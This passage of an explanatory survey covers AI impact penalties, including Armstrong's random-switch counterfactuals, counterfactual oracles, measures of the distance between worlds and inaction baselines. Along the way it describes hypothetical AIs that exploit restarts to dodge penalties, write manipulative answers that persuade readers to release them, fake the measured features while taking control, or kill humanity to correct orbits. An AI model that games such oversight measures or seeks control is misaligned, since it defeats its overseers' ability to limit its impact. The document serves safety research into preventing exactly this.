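The master assigns a value of 1 if the disciple builds at least one paperclip and 0 if it builds none. It then subtracts a penalty for the difference between the futures it expects when the switch gives a 1 and when it gives a 0. Armstrong sorts the disciples the master could write into three kinds. An idle disciple earns no value and no penalty. A disciple that builds a paperclip or two earns nearly the full value with almost no penalty, because the bomb destroys the paperclips. A disciple that takes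 over the universe to make certain of its paperclip earns slightly more value, but Armstrong hopes its penalty will be very high.

The random process hasn't run when the master writes the code, so the master can consider both outcomes without contradicting anything it knows. It also never has to imagine its own absence, since it exists in both worlds. The even odds address Christiano's worry, because neither outcome is surprising enough to suggest sabotage or faulty physics. They also make the comparison more robust than in the 2012 version of the design, where a random event only rarely erased the code, but they mean that half of all runs produce nothing.

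Another limitation is that the penalty measures only the disciple's impact. Anything the master does apart from writing code happens in both worlds and cancels out. Armstrong therefore has to assume that the master cannot affect the world in any other way, which is a strong assumption about an AI that might be far more intelligent than its designers. He also assumes that the master cannot directly alter its own penalty or the part of itself that estimates probabilities, and that it understands enough physics to identify the future that the penalty covers.

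One of his assumptions, that the master cannot trace the chaotic effects of what happens in the box, is fairly safe to get wrong. If the master can trace more of these effects than expected, it will foresee more differences between the two futures. Its penalty for every active program will then rise, making an empty program more attractive.

A reader suggested dropping the disciple and having a single AI compare the world with a model in which a resistor sat in the AI's place. This would be simpler, but it brings back the original difficulty. A reply in the same discussion noted that specifying what could have gone differently in the past may be harder than specifying what will happen if a future random event has a given outcome.

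### What the box hides

Like Armstrong's private room, the box in the 2013 design is there to hide the AI, not to contain it. He surrounds the box with a large, chaotically moving cloud of antimatter gas to turn small traces of what happened inside into unpredictable differences. Hiding the AI also requires choosing carefully what the penalty compares. Armstrong and Levinstein would exclude the AI's own electricity consumption, which immediately shows whether it is on, but would allow the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from the noise.

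Even so, if the office assistant failed to start, people would notice within an hour, and someone would check the machine.

### The restart problem

So far, ¬X has meant a world without the AI, but Armstrong and Levinstein note in another footnote that people are likely to turn the AI on again.

Suppose the gas blocks one start signal in a million, while ordinary faults, such as loose cables and failed power supplies, prevent one start in a thousand. One morning, an engineer presses the button and nothing happens. The probability that the gas is to blame is

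0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

The engineer will look for a fault. Whether or not she finds one, she will press the button again, and this time the assistant will almost certainly start. The "world without the AI" will then contain the AI by the next day.

This removes most of the penalty. The assistant answers 100 emails a day and the receptionist would have answered 60. Over 30 days, its impact should therefore be 1,200 emails. If the comparison world gets its own assistant on the second day, the worlds differ only on the first, and the measured impact is 40. The same applies to harmful actions. If the assistant is going to delete the customer database at the end of the month, it would also do so in the world where it started a day late, so the deletion adds nothing to the penalty. This is a version of the backup problem in which the backup is the same AI.

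A longer wait doesn't necessarily help. If the engineers leave the machine off for three months, the AI can prepare something that takes effect in the fourth, by which time it would have been running in both worlds. Measuring impact far in the future makes this worse. *Reduced impact AI* looks for traces of the AI 50 years later, when a late start may hardly matter.

### Armstrong's patches

Armstrong proposed one patch in *Humans get different counterfactuals* (2015). It also addresses a second risk, that people who witness a nearly impossible event will conclude that their whole understanding of the world is wrong and behave erratically. He adds another random barrier, Y, in front of the original switch. Y lets the signal through 99% of the time, and people cannot tell which of the two barriers blocked it. If the original switch fails with probability ε (epsilon), then

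P(¬Y | ¬Y or ¬X) ≈ 1 − 100ε

If ε is one in a million, a person who knows that one of the barriers blocked the signal should be 99.99% sure that it was Y. If we include the ordinary faults from before, the probability that Y is the reason for a dead machine is still about 91%. The engineers built Y themselves and know that it stops one start in a hundred, so they can plan for that outcome, for example by committing to leave the machine off or by insuring against the loss. The AI still compares X with ¬X, but in the ¬X world people now act as they had planned to after ¬Y.

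The patch depends on people keeping that commitment, even though they built the AI to use it and could restart it by pressing a button. They also have to leave it off for as long as the penalty measures impact, or the AI returns to the comparison world when the commitment ends. For an office assistant, that could mean writing off one purchase in a hundred. Armstrong adds that the method is unsuitable if ¬X is extremely dangerous.

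An impact penalty may not need both barriers. A single switch that fails 1% of the time would give people the same reason to plan ahead and cause as many failed starts. It would also satisfy Christiano's preference for conditioning on reasonably likely events. The second barrier may be more valuable for the other uses Armstrong had in mind for very rare events.

For later attempts to start the AI, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting a method from *Acausal trade barriers* (2015). That post imagines two AIs that cannot communicate. Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. Each can make either one of the items it wants or ten of the items the other wants. They are otherwise identical, so each expects the other to make the same choice, and both make ten items for the other.

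Armstrong breaks this cooperation by subtracting from Clippy's utility, p, the amount it would expect if it had never been turned on:

p′ = p − E(p | ¬X)

If both cooperate, Clippy gets ten paperclips. But Stapley would have made those ten even if Clippy had stayed off, so p′ is 10 − 10 = 0. If each makes its own item instead, Clippy gets one paperclip that would not otherwise exist, and p′ is 1. If Stapley's utility is changed in the same way, both stop cooperating.

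Armstrong and Levinstein don't work out how to adapt this to restarts. One could treat the restarted AI as the other party. The first AI would then get no credit for any result that its restarted self would have produced, so it would gain nothing from a plan that has low impact only because both versions carry it out. But it would also gain nothing from its ordinary task, since the restarted version would do that too. The subtraction removes a motive for exploiting restarts without producing a comparison world that lacks the AI.

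### Erasing the answer instead of the activation

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke apply a random event to an AI's output. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Its answers can still change the world, and an oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to make them come true. If it predicts that a company will fail, investors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A capable enough oracle might also write an answer that persuades its readers to release it.

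In their design, the counterfactual oracle, a random event E occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If E doesn't occur, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

R = I · S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity to predict and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, that gives the highest expected score to an answer equal to the expected value of F. Since the oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody does, and it gains nothing from a manipulative answer.

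Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a prediction, the counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6, and once people read this, the company earns 7.8. An oracle rewarded for being right about the published figure would do best to answer 10.5, because publishing that prediction makes it true. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero when its answers were erased, but not when people read them, so it had learned, as intended, to predict what profits would be if nobody read its answers.

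Like the master, the oracle exists whichever way a future random event turns out. It has an advantage over both impact penalty designs because erasures really happen while it is in use, and each one shows how accurate it is about a world that its answer didn't affect. An AI whose start signal failed isn't running, so it can't learn from the failure. However, the oracle's questions must have answers that the automatic system can check. Asking whether a medical treatment will work, for instance, is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure.

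Oracles face a problem much like the restart problem. If people respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first may predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again, and they want a prediction of F's value given that both answers are erased. An impact penalty could likewise condition on the failure of every start signal, including later attempts. But if each signal fails once in a million times, the chance of two failures in a row is one in a trillion, which brings back the problem of strange beliefs.

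Other people's oracles cause the same problem. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a commenter imagines several groups that each build an oracle to predict the stock market. If they don't coordinate their erasures, each oracle learns from periods in which people were reading the others' predictions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that the safety of a counterfactual oracle depends on which counterfactual it uses, and that the ones researchers know how to implement are less safe than some they don't know how to implement.

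Erasures don't have to occur in reality. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two linked copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the AI uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but they have no real erasures to check the model against.

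## Measuring the difference between the two worlds

The random switch lets an AI make two predictions about the future, one for the case where it turned on (X) and one for the case where it stayed off (¬X). To calculate a penalty, the designers need a rule that turns the difference between these predictions into a number. A natural rule would be to go through every possible future, compare its probability in the two predictions, and add up the differences.

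This doesn't work, because no future has a positive probability in both predictions. A signal that arrives leaves particles in different places from a signal that the gas blocks, and the differences grow over time. In full physical detail, every future contains either an AI that ran or one that didn't, so its probability is zero in one of the predictions. The gaps then add up to 2, the highest possible total, whether the AI answers emails or conquers the planet. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge of their approach. People would mind if the AI escaped and eliminated humanity, but not if the US president's atoms ended up slightly to the left of where they would have been.

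A penalty that is the same for every plan has no effect on which plan the AI chooses. In *low impact*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warns that this problem might not show up in training. An AI penalized for the number of things it affects may start with a crude model of the world, in which each action affects only a few things. It will then choose plans with few effects, as intended. If it later learns that everything it does slightly affects every particle within reach, all its plans will have the same maximum penalty, and it will behave as if it had no penalty. Penalizing the AI for how far atoms move could also fail, because that measure could drop to zero once the AI concludes that the world consists of quarks and stops using atoms in its model.

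### Grouping worlds by their features

Armstrong and Levinstein's first solution is coarse-graining, which treats two worlds as the same if they match on a chosen list of features. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think a superintelligent AI would require millions or billions of these features, and they call the method "twenty billion questions".

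V_w is the list of values that the features take in world w. Worlds with the same list belong to the same cell. A cell can contain both worlds where the AI ran and worlds where it didn't, so the cell's probability given X can be close to its probability given ¬X. Thirty yes-or-no features are enough for about a billion cells, and a billion features give far more cells than there are particles in the reachable universe.

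The features don't have to be things people care about. Armstrong and Levinstein want them to be so varied that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. They accept that an AI already in control of the world could set every feature to its expected value, so the penalty has to deter the AI before it gains that control.

Nobody needs to measure the features, because the AI estimates them. Their definitions can also be rough. For example, the designers could define the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange as the signal on a particular wire, even though that wire would carry something else in a world without the exchange. *The mathematics of reduced impact* was more cautious about such definitions, because an AI might take over while leaving the measurements untouched, and a signal on a wire is easy to fake. The defence is that the AI would have to fake all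 of the measurements at once.

### The largest gap in probability

Armstrong and Levinstein's first measure takes the cell whose probability differs most between the two predictions:

R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Here is a constructed example with three cells.

| | Without the AI | With a modest AI | With an AI that takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Cell B | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0 |
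| Cell C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Largest gap, R | – | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The modest AI shifts a little probability from A to B, so R is 0.05. The other AI makes C certain, which raises C's probability by 0.8, so R is 0.8. If the task is worth at most 1 and the penalty's weight μ is 10, the modest AI's penalty is 0.5, which can be less than the task is worth. Taking control is never worthwhile because its penalty is 8. The weight matters a lot because R can't exceed 1, although Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a penalty with no upper limit.

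The same example shows why they leave out features tied directly to the switch, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. Suppose we add a feature that records whether the AI is drawing power. Each cell splits into two, one for worlds where the AI is on and one for those where it is off. Cell A with the power off has a probability of 0.5 without the AI and 0 with it, so R is at least 0.5 for any AI that runs. An AI that does nothing and the modest AI both get 0.5, so the penalty no longer distinguishes them.

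The largest-gap measure also has a serious weakness, which another constructed example brings out. Suppose there are N equally likely cells, and an AI moves all the probability into half of them. Those cells go from 1/N to 2/N and the rest go to zero. Every gap is 1/N, so R = 1/N. With a million cells, R is one in a million, even though the AI has ruled out half of all the possible futures. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps, gives a more sensible result:

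½ × N × 1/N = ½

This problem gets worse as the designers add features, even though the long list was supposed to make the AI's impact harder to hide. R can only be large if some cell is likely in at least one of the two predictions. If the list includes thirty independent fifty-fifty features that the AI doesn't affect, no cell has a probability above one in a billion. An AI could then take over every government on Earth and have an R of almost zero, as long as the weather in enough places stayed unpredictable.

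Armstrong and Levinstein say softer versions of the formula could also work, and *The mathematics of reduced impact* had already suggested adding up the gaps. However, the total has the reverse problem. Suppose the AI raises the chance of "yes" from 50% to 51% for each of a million independent yes-or-no features. Each change is small, but someone who saw all million answers could tell almost for certain whether the AI had run. The total variation distance is therefore close to 1, and taking over the world could hardly increase it.

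Naiff and Goel give a version that compares the features themselves instead of the probabilities of cells. If φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in the actual state s, and s′ is the baseline state, the measure is

D = E[max |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′)|]

with the maximum taken over all the features. This reflects how far a feature moves, so a 50% fall in a country's income counts for more than a 1% fall. It also requires a common scale for air pressure, share prices and everything else on the list. And since only the largest change counts, an AI that has already changed one feature can change all the others by the same amount at no extra cost.

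### The value of knowing that the AI ran

We can also think of an AI's impact as how much we would learn about the future of the world from finding out that it had been turned on. If the office assistant has a low impact, we should learn little from finding out that it started this morning, but if an AI is about to seize power, the fact that it started is one of the most important things anyone could know.

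The difficulty is in defining importance. *The mathematics of reduced impact* compares the name of the next US president with the name of a plant in Armstrong's garden. The president seems more important, but not to someone who wants to track every particle. Within eight minutes, the choice of plant will have affected the positions of atoms in the sun. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore measure importance with a large set of utility functions, each of which scores worlds in a different way:

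R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

The maximum is over every utility function u′ in the set and every collection S of facts compatible with both X and ¬X. If R is small, knowing whether the AI ran makes little difference to the expected value of any of these functions, whatever else we know.

Including other facts makes the measure harder to cheat. Suppose an AI's plan will raise a family's income by $10,000 if interest rates go up and lower it by $10,000 if they go down, and both are equally likely. The family's expected income is the same with or without the AI, so a measure that ignored other facts would be 0. If S includes the fact that interest rates went up, the difference is $10,000.

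The result depends on which utility functions are in the set. Multiplying one of them by a thousand makes its differences a thousand times larger, so the designers have to put them all on a comparable scale. They also have to exclude any function that depends directly on whether the AI was on. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI or another superintelligence could choose a set that probably includes everything humans care about. But an AI that could be trusted to do that would already have solved much of the problem that low impact was meant to avoid. In small environments, however, random reward functions were enough for attainable utility.

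*The mathematics of reduced impact* also describes a variation based on whether the AI changes which facts matter. In a world with no powerful AI, the name of the next president matters more than whether some complicated combination of lights and sounds could take control of a human mind. If an AI is trying to take over, the second fact may matter more. Armstrong thought it would be immensely difficult for an AI to take over while keeping the relative importance of every fact the same. But he had no clear way to calculate that importance, so the idea is not yet usable as a penalty.

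### How much evidence reveals the AI

Under Armstrong and Levinstein's third measure, an AI has low impact if nobody can later tell that it ran. They compare such an AI to someone who lived in London in the 19th century. If we can't tell from all the evidence we have today whether this person existed, they probably had very little impact.

To make this precise, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, whose probabilities are P. It examines the world at some later time, perhaps 50 years after the switch event. The AI can't carry out the ideal reasoner's calculations, but it can estimate their results, and E′ is the expected value according to the AI. The simplest version of the measure is

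R = E′(|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|)

where g is what the reasoner finds and b is background information from before the switch. The goal is for R to be zero. An ideal reasoner with complete information about the future might always be able to detect the AI, however, so Armstrong and Levinstein have another version in which the reasoner receives the information in a random order. R is then the smallest fraction of it, ρ (rho), at which the evidence is expected to be more than ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other:

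R = the smallest ρ for which E′[P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b)] > 10, or the same with X and ¬X swapped

Suppose the future consists of 10,000 independent records. If an AI has reshaped the world so much that each record multiplies the odds that the AI was present by 1.1, the reasoner needs 25 records to pass the threshold, and R is 0.0025. If each record multiplies the odds by only 1.001, the reasoner needs 2,304 records, and R is about 0.23.

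A larger R therefore means a lower impact, whereas a penalty should rise with impact. Putting this R into U = u − μR would reward the AI for leaving traces everywhere. Using 1 − R would fix this, but 1/R would be riskier because it grows without limit as R approaches zero. Yudkowsky recalls seeing a proposed penalty on a whiteboard with a denominator that could get very close to zero. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties.

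The formula also breaks down if even one record could exist only if the AI had run, such as an entry in its own activity log. Any random sample has some chance of including that record, and the ratio is infinite for any sample that does. The expected ratio is therefore infinite even for very small samples, so R is close to zero however carefully the AI behaves. As with the electricity meter, the designers would have to remove every such record from the comparison.

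A deeper objection is that harm can be real without being detectable later. Murdering the forgotten Londoner would have mattered even if no trace of the murder survived.

### Comparing the shapes of the two predictions

The last approach tries to avoid choosing any features. Without a powerful AI, probability is spread over many different future worlds. A powerful AI that pursues a goal will probably concentrate that probability on the few worlds that suit its goal. Designers could therefore compare general properties of the two distributions, such as their average, spread and number of peaks, without matching up individual worlds.

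The weakness, as Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge, is that two distributions can look alike while describing very different futures. Suppose the probabilities of a good harvest, a poor harvest and a famine are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without the AI, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 with it. The two distributions are equally concentrated, but the AI has made a famine two and a half times as likely. An AI might also find a way to make its ideal future look as uncertain as an ordinary one.

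The standard way to compare two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P₍¬X₎ ‖ P₍X₎) = Σ P(w | ¬X) · log [P(w | ¬X) / P(w | X)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly someone would be misled by expecting P(w | X) when P(w | ¬X) is correct. Here it is always infinite, because a world where the AI never turned on has some probability given ¬X but none given X, so the formula divides by zero. Swapping the two distributions causes the same problem with worlds where the AI did turn on.

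Coarse-graining would help only partly. In the three-cell example, the divergence for the modest AI is about 0.006, but for the AI that takes control it is still infinite, because that AI makes cells A and B impossible. An AI that ruled out a single one-in-a-billion cell would also get an infinite penalty, though that penalty may seem right for the AI that takes control.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest trying bounded Bregman divergences, from another family of measures for comparing distributions, but they leave open whether these would work. *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggests measuring how much extra information it takes to describe one distribution to someone who already knows the other. But the shortest description might be just the AI's source code and the fact that it ran, which could be very short even if the AI had transformed the world.

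### Whether a measure can do without human values

Someone has to choose the features, and it is hard to see how to do that without relying on human values. Low impact was supposed to save designers from having to specify those values.

Naiff and Goel illustrate this with an argument from Armstrong, which they call the orbit imbalance problem. Suppose designers try to measure impact neutrally by tracking large physical objects such as animals, mountains and planets. The AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human is a trivial change compared with moving that much mass, so the AI might kill everyone if that helped it correct the orbits. Designers therefore need to include the things people care about, and also leave out or give little weight to large changes that nobody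 cares about.

Lindner and colleagues give a more everyday example. An AI runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste and another produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen, so the AI will choose the toxic one. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and the AI still chooses the toxic reaction under a low one. The measure has to distinguish between the two kinds of waste. They add that an advanced AI may benefit from changing how it represents the world, in which case designers would lose control over how coarse its features are.

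Armstrong, Krakovna, Turner and Koen Holtman debated this in the comments on Krakovna's 2020 post. Armstrong argued that impact measures need more "semantic structure", meaning information about what things are and why they matter. In his example, a pedestrian going from alive to dead is bad, while a pigeon going from standing on the road to flying is fine. Krakovna replied that this example doesn't show a need for semantic structure. She said that relative reachability and attainable utility already penalise the death more, since hitting a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon.

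Holtman then asked about an AI that has to choose between driving over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have very particular views about the relative value of these lives, and he doubted that designers could capture those views by adjusting a few constants in a formula that counts lost options.

Turner answered that he thought stopping a very capable AI from seizing power would not need semantic structure, if a clean solution exists. He agreed that fully preventing ordinary side effects, such as running over ten cats instead of two pigeons, would need semantic structure. He also mentioned harm too far away to affect the agent's own options. For example, if an agent with an attainable utility penalty causes vases to break on the other side of the planet, its ability to achieve its goals may not change.

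Krakovna clarified that she wanted to use as little semantic structure as possible but thought designers probably couldn't avoid it entirely. An AI might learn much of it without direct human input, for instance by observing how people have arranged the world. Holtman replied that this still brings in human values. Even a rule as simple as "keep the world much as it is" contains a huge amount of information about what people want, because people made the world that way.

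By the end, nobody in the discussion was defending a completely value-free measure of ordinary side effects. The following year, in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that a measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. She mentioned another of Armstrong's examples, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This doesn't matter if the water is ordinary, but it might if the water is special, and you need information about people's preferences to know whether it does. She suggested putting that information into the choice of features or the weights on different outcomes.

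If human values have to come in anyway, designers might wonder why they shouldn't just teach the AI those values directly. Krakovna was unsure whether learning an impact measure would be any easier, but thought that a separate low-impact term might at least make the AI's objective easier to understand. Naiff and Goel give several reasons why it could be easier:

- **The measure only has to be accurate for small impacts.** If the AI never goes beyond a certain level of impact, it doesn't matter much whether the measure rates one catastrophe as twice as bad as another.
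- **Mistakes in one direction are fairly safe.** Overestimating an impact makes the AI less useful but not more dangerous.
- **Features can stand in for other features.** People may not value the moon for itself, but its disappearance would affect so many things they do value that it makes sense to include it.
- **People may agree more about impact than about value.** Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that invading Poland was a major event. Where people disagree, designers can use the highest estimate.

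The last suggestion could be very restrictive, since almost any change will be important to someone among millions of people. The other reasons are stronger, especially for an AI that might try to take over. A feature list also has an advantage over relative reachability and attainable utility, which measure what the agent itself can do. An agent may get around a limit on its own power by building a second, more powerful agent. A feature list compares only the resulting worlds, so it doesn't matter which agent causes a change.

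Recent proposals make the human choices explicit. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* builds on attainable utility but lets designers replace its reward functions with any scoring functions they like. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which puts a price on the risky actions of AI agents, uses a short list of features written into a contract. The list can include financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments and security permissions. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for at least one of these compared with a no-op, and the agent can't freely undo the change within time and cost limits set by the contract. For the office assistant, drafting a reply to a customer wouldn't count as a side effect, but sending it would. The contract also fixes the no-op in advance,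 so that the firm can't look at the price first and then choose the baseline that makes it lowest.

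## Estimating the world in which the agent did nothing

Every impact measure compares the actual world with one that didn't happen. The firm can count the emails its assistant answered today, but it has to estimate what would have happened to them if the assistant had done nothing. In a small simulation, this estimate can be exact. Elsewhere it is a forecast that nobody can check directly, and errors in the forecast make the penalty less accurate.

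### Running a second copy

With an exact simulator, designers can run the environment twice. Krakovna and colleagues give the procedure in their 2020 paper. They use it to reward an agent for keeping future tasks achievable, but it works for any penalty with an inaction baseline:

1. Copy the starting state, so that the agent's world and the baseline world begin the same.
2. At each time step, let the agent act in its world and take the no-op in the copy.
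3. Compare the two states with the deviation measure and charge the penalty.
4. Repeat until the episode ends.

The actual world and the copy in which the agent does nothing have to stay at the same time step. On the sushi conveyor belt, the dish moves one square after every action. If the copy fell one step behind, the dish would be in different squares in the two worlds, and the agent would be penalized for a difference it didn't cause.

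The second copy roughly doubles the amount of simulation, since an episode of 100 steps needs 100 extra no-op steps. The stepwise inaction baseline can require far more, because it restarts the comparison at every step. If each restart involves two rollouts of 50 steps, the same episode needs about 10,000 extra steps.

Getting an exact simulator is usually harder. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to predict the result of each no-op, and listed this dependence among the obstacles to using the method in more complex environments. In the 2020 paper, the agent instead learned the results of no-ops by trying them, and assumed that nothing would change in any state where it hadn't tried one. This worked about as well as an exact model in their gridworlds, but it would be riskier in a kitchen, where a robot that had never stood idle beside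 a boiling pan would assume that the pan wouldn't boil over if left alone.

### A penalty that depends on the clock

Suppose the sushi takes five steps to reach a customer, who eats it. At step 2, the agent moves the dish to a counter and leaves it there. An impact measure that compares whether the dish has been eaten in each world gives 0 at step 3, when it is uneaten in both. The measure gives 1 at step 8, because the customer has eaten the dish in the baseline, although nothing in the agent's world has changed since step 3.

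This is awkward for reinforcement learning. Standard algorithms assume the Markov property, which here means the reward depends on the current state and action, not on how long the episode has lasted. Designers can restore the property by including the time step in the state, but then the agent has more to learn. An environment with 1,000 states and 100 time steps becomes one with 100,000 states.

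Krakovna suggested two alternatives in a 2020 post. The first is to simulate the no-op policy from the start, pick one state from that run and use it as the baseline throughout. The penalty then doesn't depend on the time step, but the agent's current state is no longer compared with a baseline state from the same time step. If the chosen state comes from before the customer eats the sushi, the meal counts as a change, and the agent again has a reason to prevent it.

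The second is to apply a single penalty at the start of the episode. The designers simulate the agent's policy and the no-op policy, then compare the results. A commenter called Flo objected that this penalty depends on the agent's complete policy, so it was unclear how it would make standard algorithms easier to apply. Krakovna replied that designers could choose a random number N, run each policy for N steps and compare the two final states. She acknowledged that this requires a complete model of the environment, whereas a no-op run requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing. Also, once the agent has received the penalty, nothing further discourages it from abandoning the simulated policy.

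### What randomness does to the comparison

So far, the two copies have differed only because of the agent. Randomness can make them differ even if the agent does nothing.

Imagine a share price that goes up or down by 1 at every step, with equal probability. The agent has no influence on it. We run two copies of this market, and the agent takes the no-op in both. After 100 steps, the price in each copy has a variance of 100. If the copies are independent, the difference between them has a variance of 200, so its standard deviation is

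√200 ≈ 14

An idle agent would therefore be penalized for chance differences between the copies. If both copies use the same random numbers, the difference is exactly 0 at every step. The probability distribution of the price is always the same in both copies, whether or not they share random numbers.

Comparing individual states therefore makes sense only if the two worlds share their randomness. In a simulator, designers can start both copies from the same seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers. But if one of the agent's actions makes the program draw an extra random number, the copies' later draws will no longer match. Giving each random process its own seed avoids this.

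Krakovna and colleagues show why the distinction matters using an example in which a human walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. If chance events in the two worlds were independent, the vase would be broken in one world and whole in the other 18% of the time, even if the agent did nothing. The researchers would therefore like to compare worlds with the same random seed, but they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

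Another option is to compare probability distributions instead of individual states. An idle agent then gets no penalty, since its two distributions are identical. But this can miss harm in individual cases. Suppose a robot always keeps the human out of the room but breaks the vase itself in a random 10% of runs. The probability of a broken vase is still 10%. Yet in 9% of runs the robot has broken a vase that would have survived, and in another 9% it has saved one that the human would have broken.

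*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) used distributions to score agents in a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, and some levels contain objects that create new living cells at random. For the baseline, Wainwright and Eckersley ran a copy of the level without the agent for as long as the agent's episode lasted, then recorded the next 1,000 states. They also recorded 1,000 states after the agent had finished, and measured how far the average pattern of cells had shifted between the two sets.

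Even without an agent, two random runs differed by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so cutting it to 1% would take about 100,000 states. The method also uses 1,000 successive states of one run in place of many separate runs. That is reasonable for a small board that keeps returning to similar patterns, but not for an election, which happens once.

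### Copying a software environment

Software is one of the few real settings where designers can copy much of an agent's environment. *Planarian* (2026) deals with saving, branching and rolling back the state of such an environment, so that an AI agent can try different plans without their effects interfering with each other. It notes that this has to cover remote state as well as local state.

The same setup could provide an inaction baseline. The firm would copy its email system and databases, then run the assistant in one copy and leave it idle in the other. Both copies would need the same clock and incoming emails, just as simulated copies need the same seed. But the firm can't copy its customers. If the assistant offers a customer a refund, her reply depends on that offer, and somebody has to guess what she would have written without it.

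*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use business software, takes a simpler approach. It runs each task in an isolated environment and compares the state before and after. Any change that the task didn't call for counts as a side effect, and the agent fails. This starting-state baseline works here because, if nothing else is changing the data, an idle agent would have left it unchanged. In a live office, the same baseline would count colleagues' edits as the agent's side effects.

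*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead counts the agent's unauthorised actions, including in runs where it completed the task. This can detect a deletion that the agent later reversed, which a comparison of the final states would miss. However, a permitted change can trigger an unwanted one elsewhere, which a list of unauthorised actions might not include.

### Learned models of the world

When nobody can copy the environment, an agent can learn a world model, which predicts the result of each action. It could then use the model to estimate what would have happened if it had done nothing. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a model can produce plausible futures for two actions and still give the wrong answer, because hidden background conditions may differ between the two futures.

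More data does not necessarily fix this. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proved that ordinary records of actions and outcomes cannot, on their own, determine what a different action would have led to under the same hidden conditions, however much data the model has and however powerful it is. Suppose an action produces a random result U, evenly spread between 0 and 1. Under one theory, the alternative action would have produced U as well, and under another it would have produced 1 − U. Both theories predict the same spread of results for each action, and each occasion shows the result of only one action, so the records cannot show which theory is right. Yet if the actual result was 0.9, the alternative action would have produced 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second.

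*WhatIf* (2026), a paper about robots that handle objects, gives a similar example in which the difference between two actions is either 0 or −2U. In the share-price example, if one copy's price rises whenever the other's falls, each still looks like the same random walk. But the standard deviation of the difference after 100 steps is 20, compared with 0 for shared randomness and 14 for independent copies. An agent could therefore predict prices perfectly and still not know which of these impact penalties to apply.

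Extra assumptions can settle the question. *Counterfactual World Models* assumes that the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces over a short time. Applied to an inaction baseline, its method gives

estimated result of doing nothing = actual result + predicted result of doing nothing − predicted result of the action

For example, suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres with its motor on and 0 metres with it off. The boat runs its motor and travels 13 metres. An unseen current presumably added the extra 3 metres, so the estimate for an idle boat is 13 + 0 − 10 = 3 metres, rather than the model's prediction of 0.

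On four simulated systems, the models explained 38–46% of the variation in the true alternative outcomes without this correction and 86–96% with it. The corrected models also beat a predictor that had the true simulator but didn't know which disturbance had occurred. The method can fail when objects collide or when the disturbance changes how strongly an action works, as a worn motor does. Failing on collisions is a serious problem for impact penalties, because robots break things such as vases by colliding with them. The guarantee also covers only short transitions, while an inaction baseline may go back months.

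*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains models to edit a recorded run instead of generating a new one. The training data are pairs of outcomes that share the same randomness. Where such pairs aren't available, the method infers the noise that would make the model produce an observed outcome, then reuses that noise with a different action.

Kim and colleagues want to help agents learn which actions earn more reward, and for that purpose they can choose any theory of the hidden randomness that fits the environment. A different choice may make learning noisier, but it doesn't bias the result. The choice matters more for an impact penalty, because the penalty is the size of the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

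### Chaos

Sharing randomness doesn't help much in a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow large. If a difference of one part in a billion doubles every day, it becomes as large as the thing we are measuring in 30 days. Weather behaves roughly this way, and a robot disturbs the air whenever it moves.

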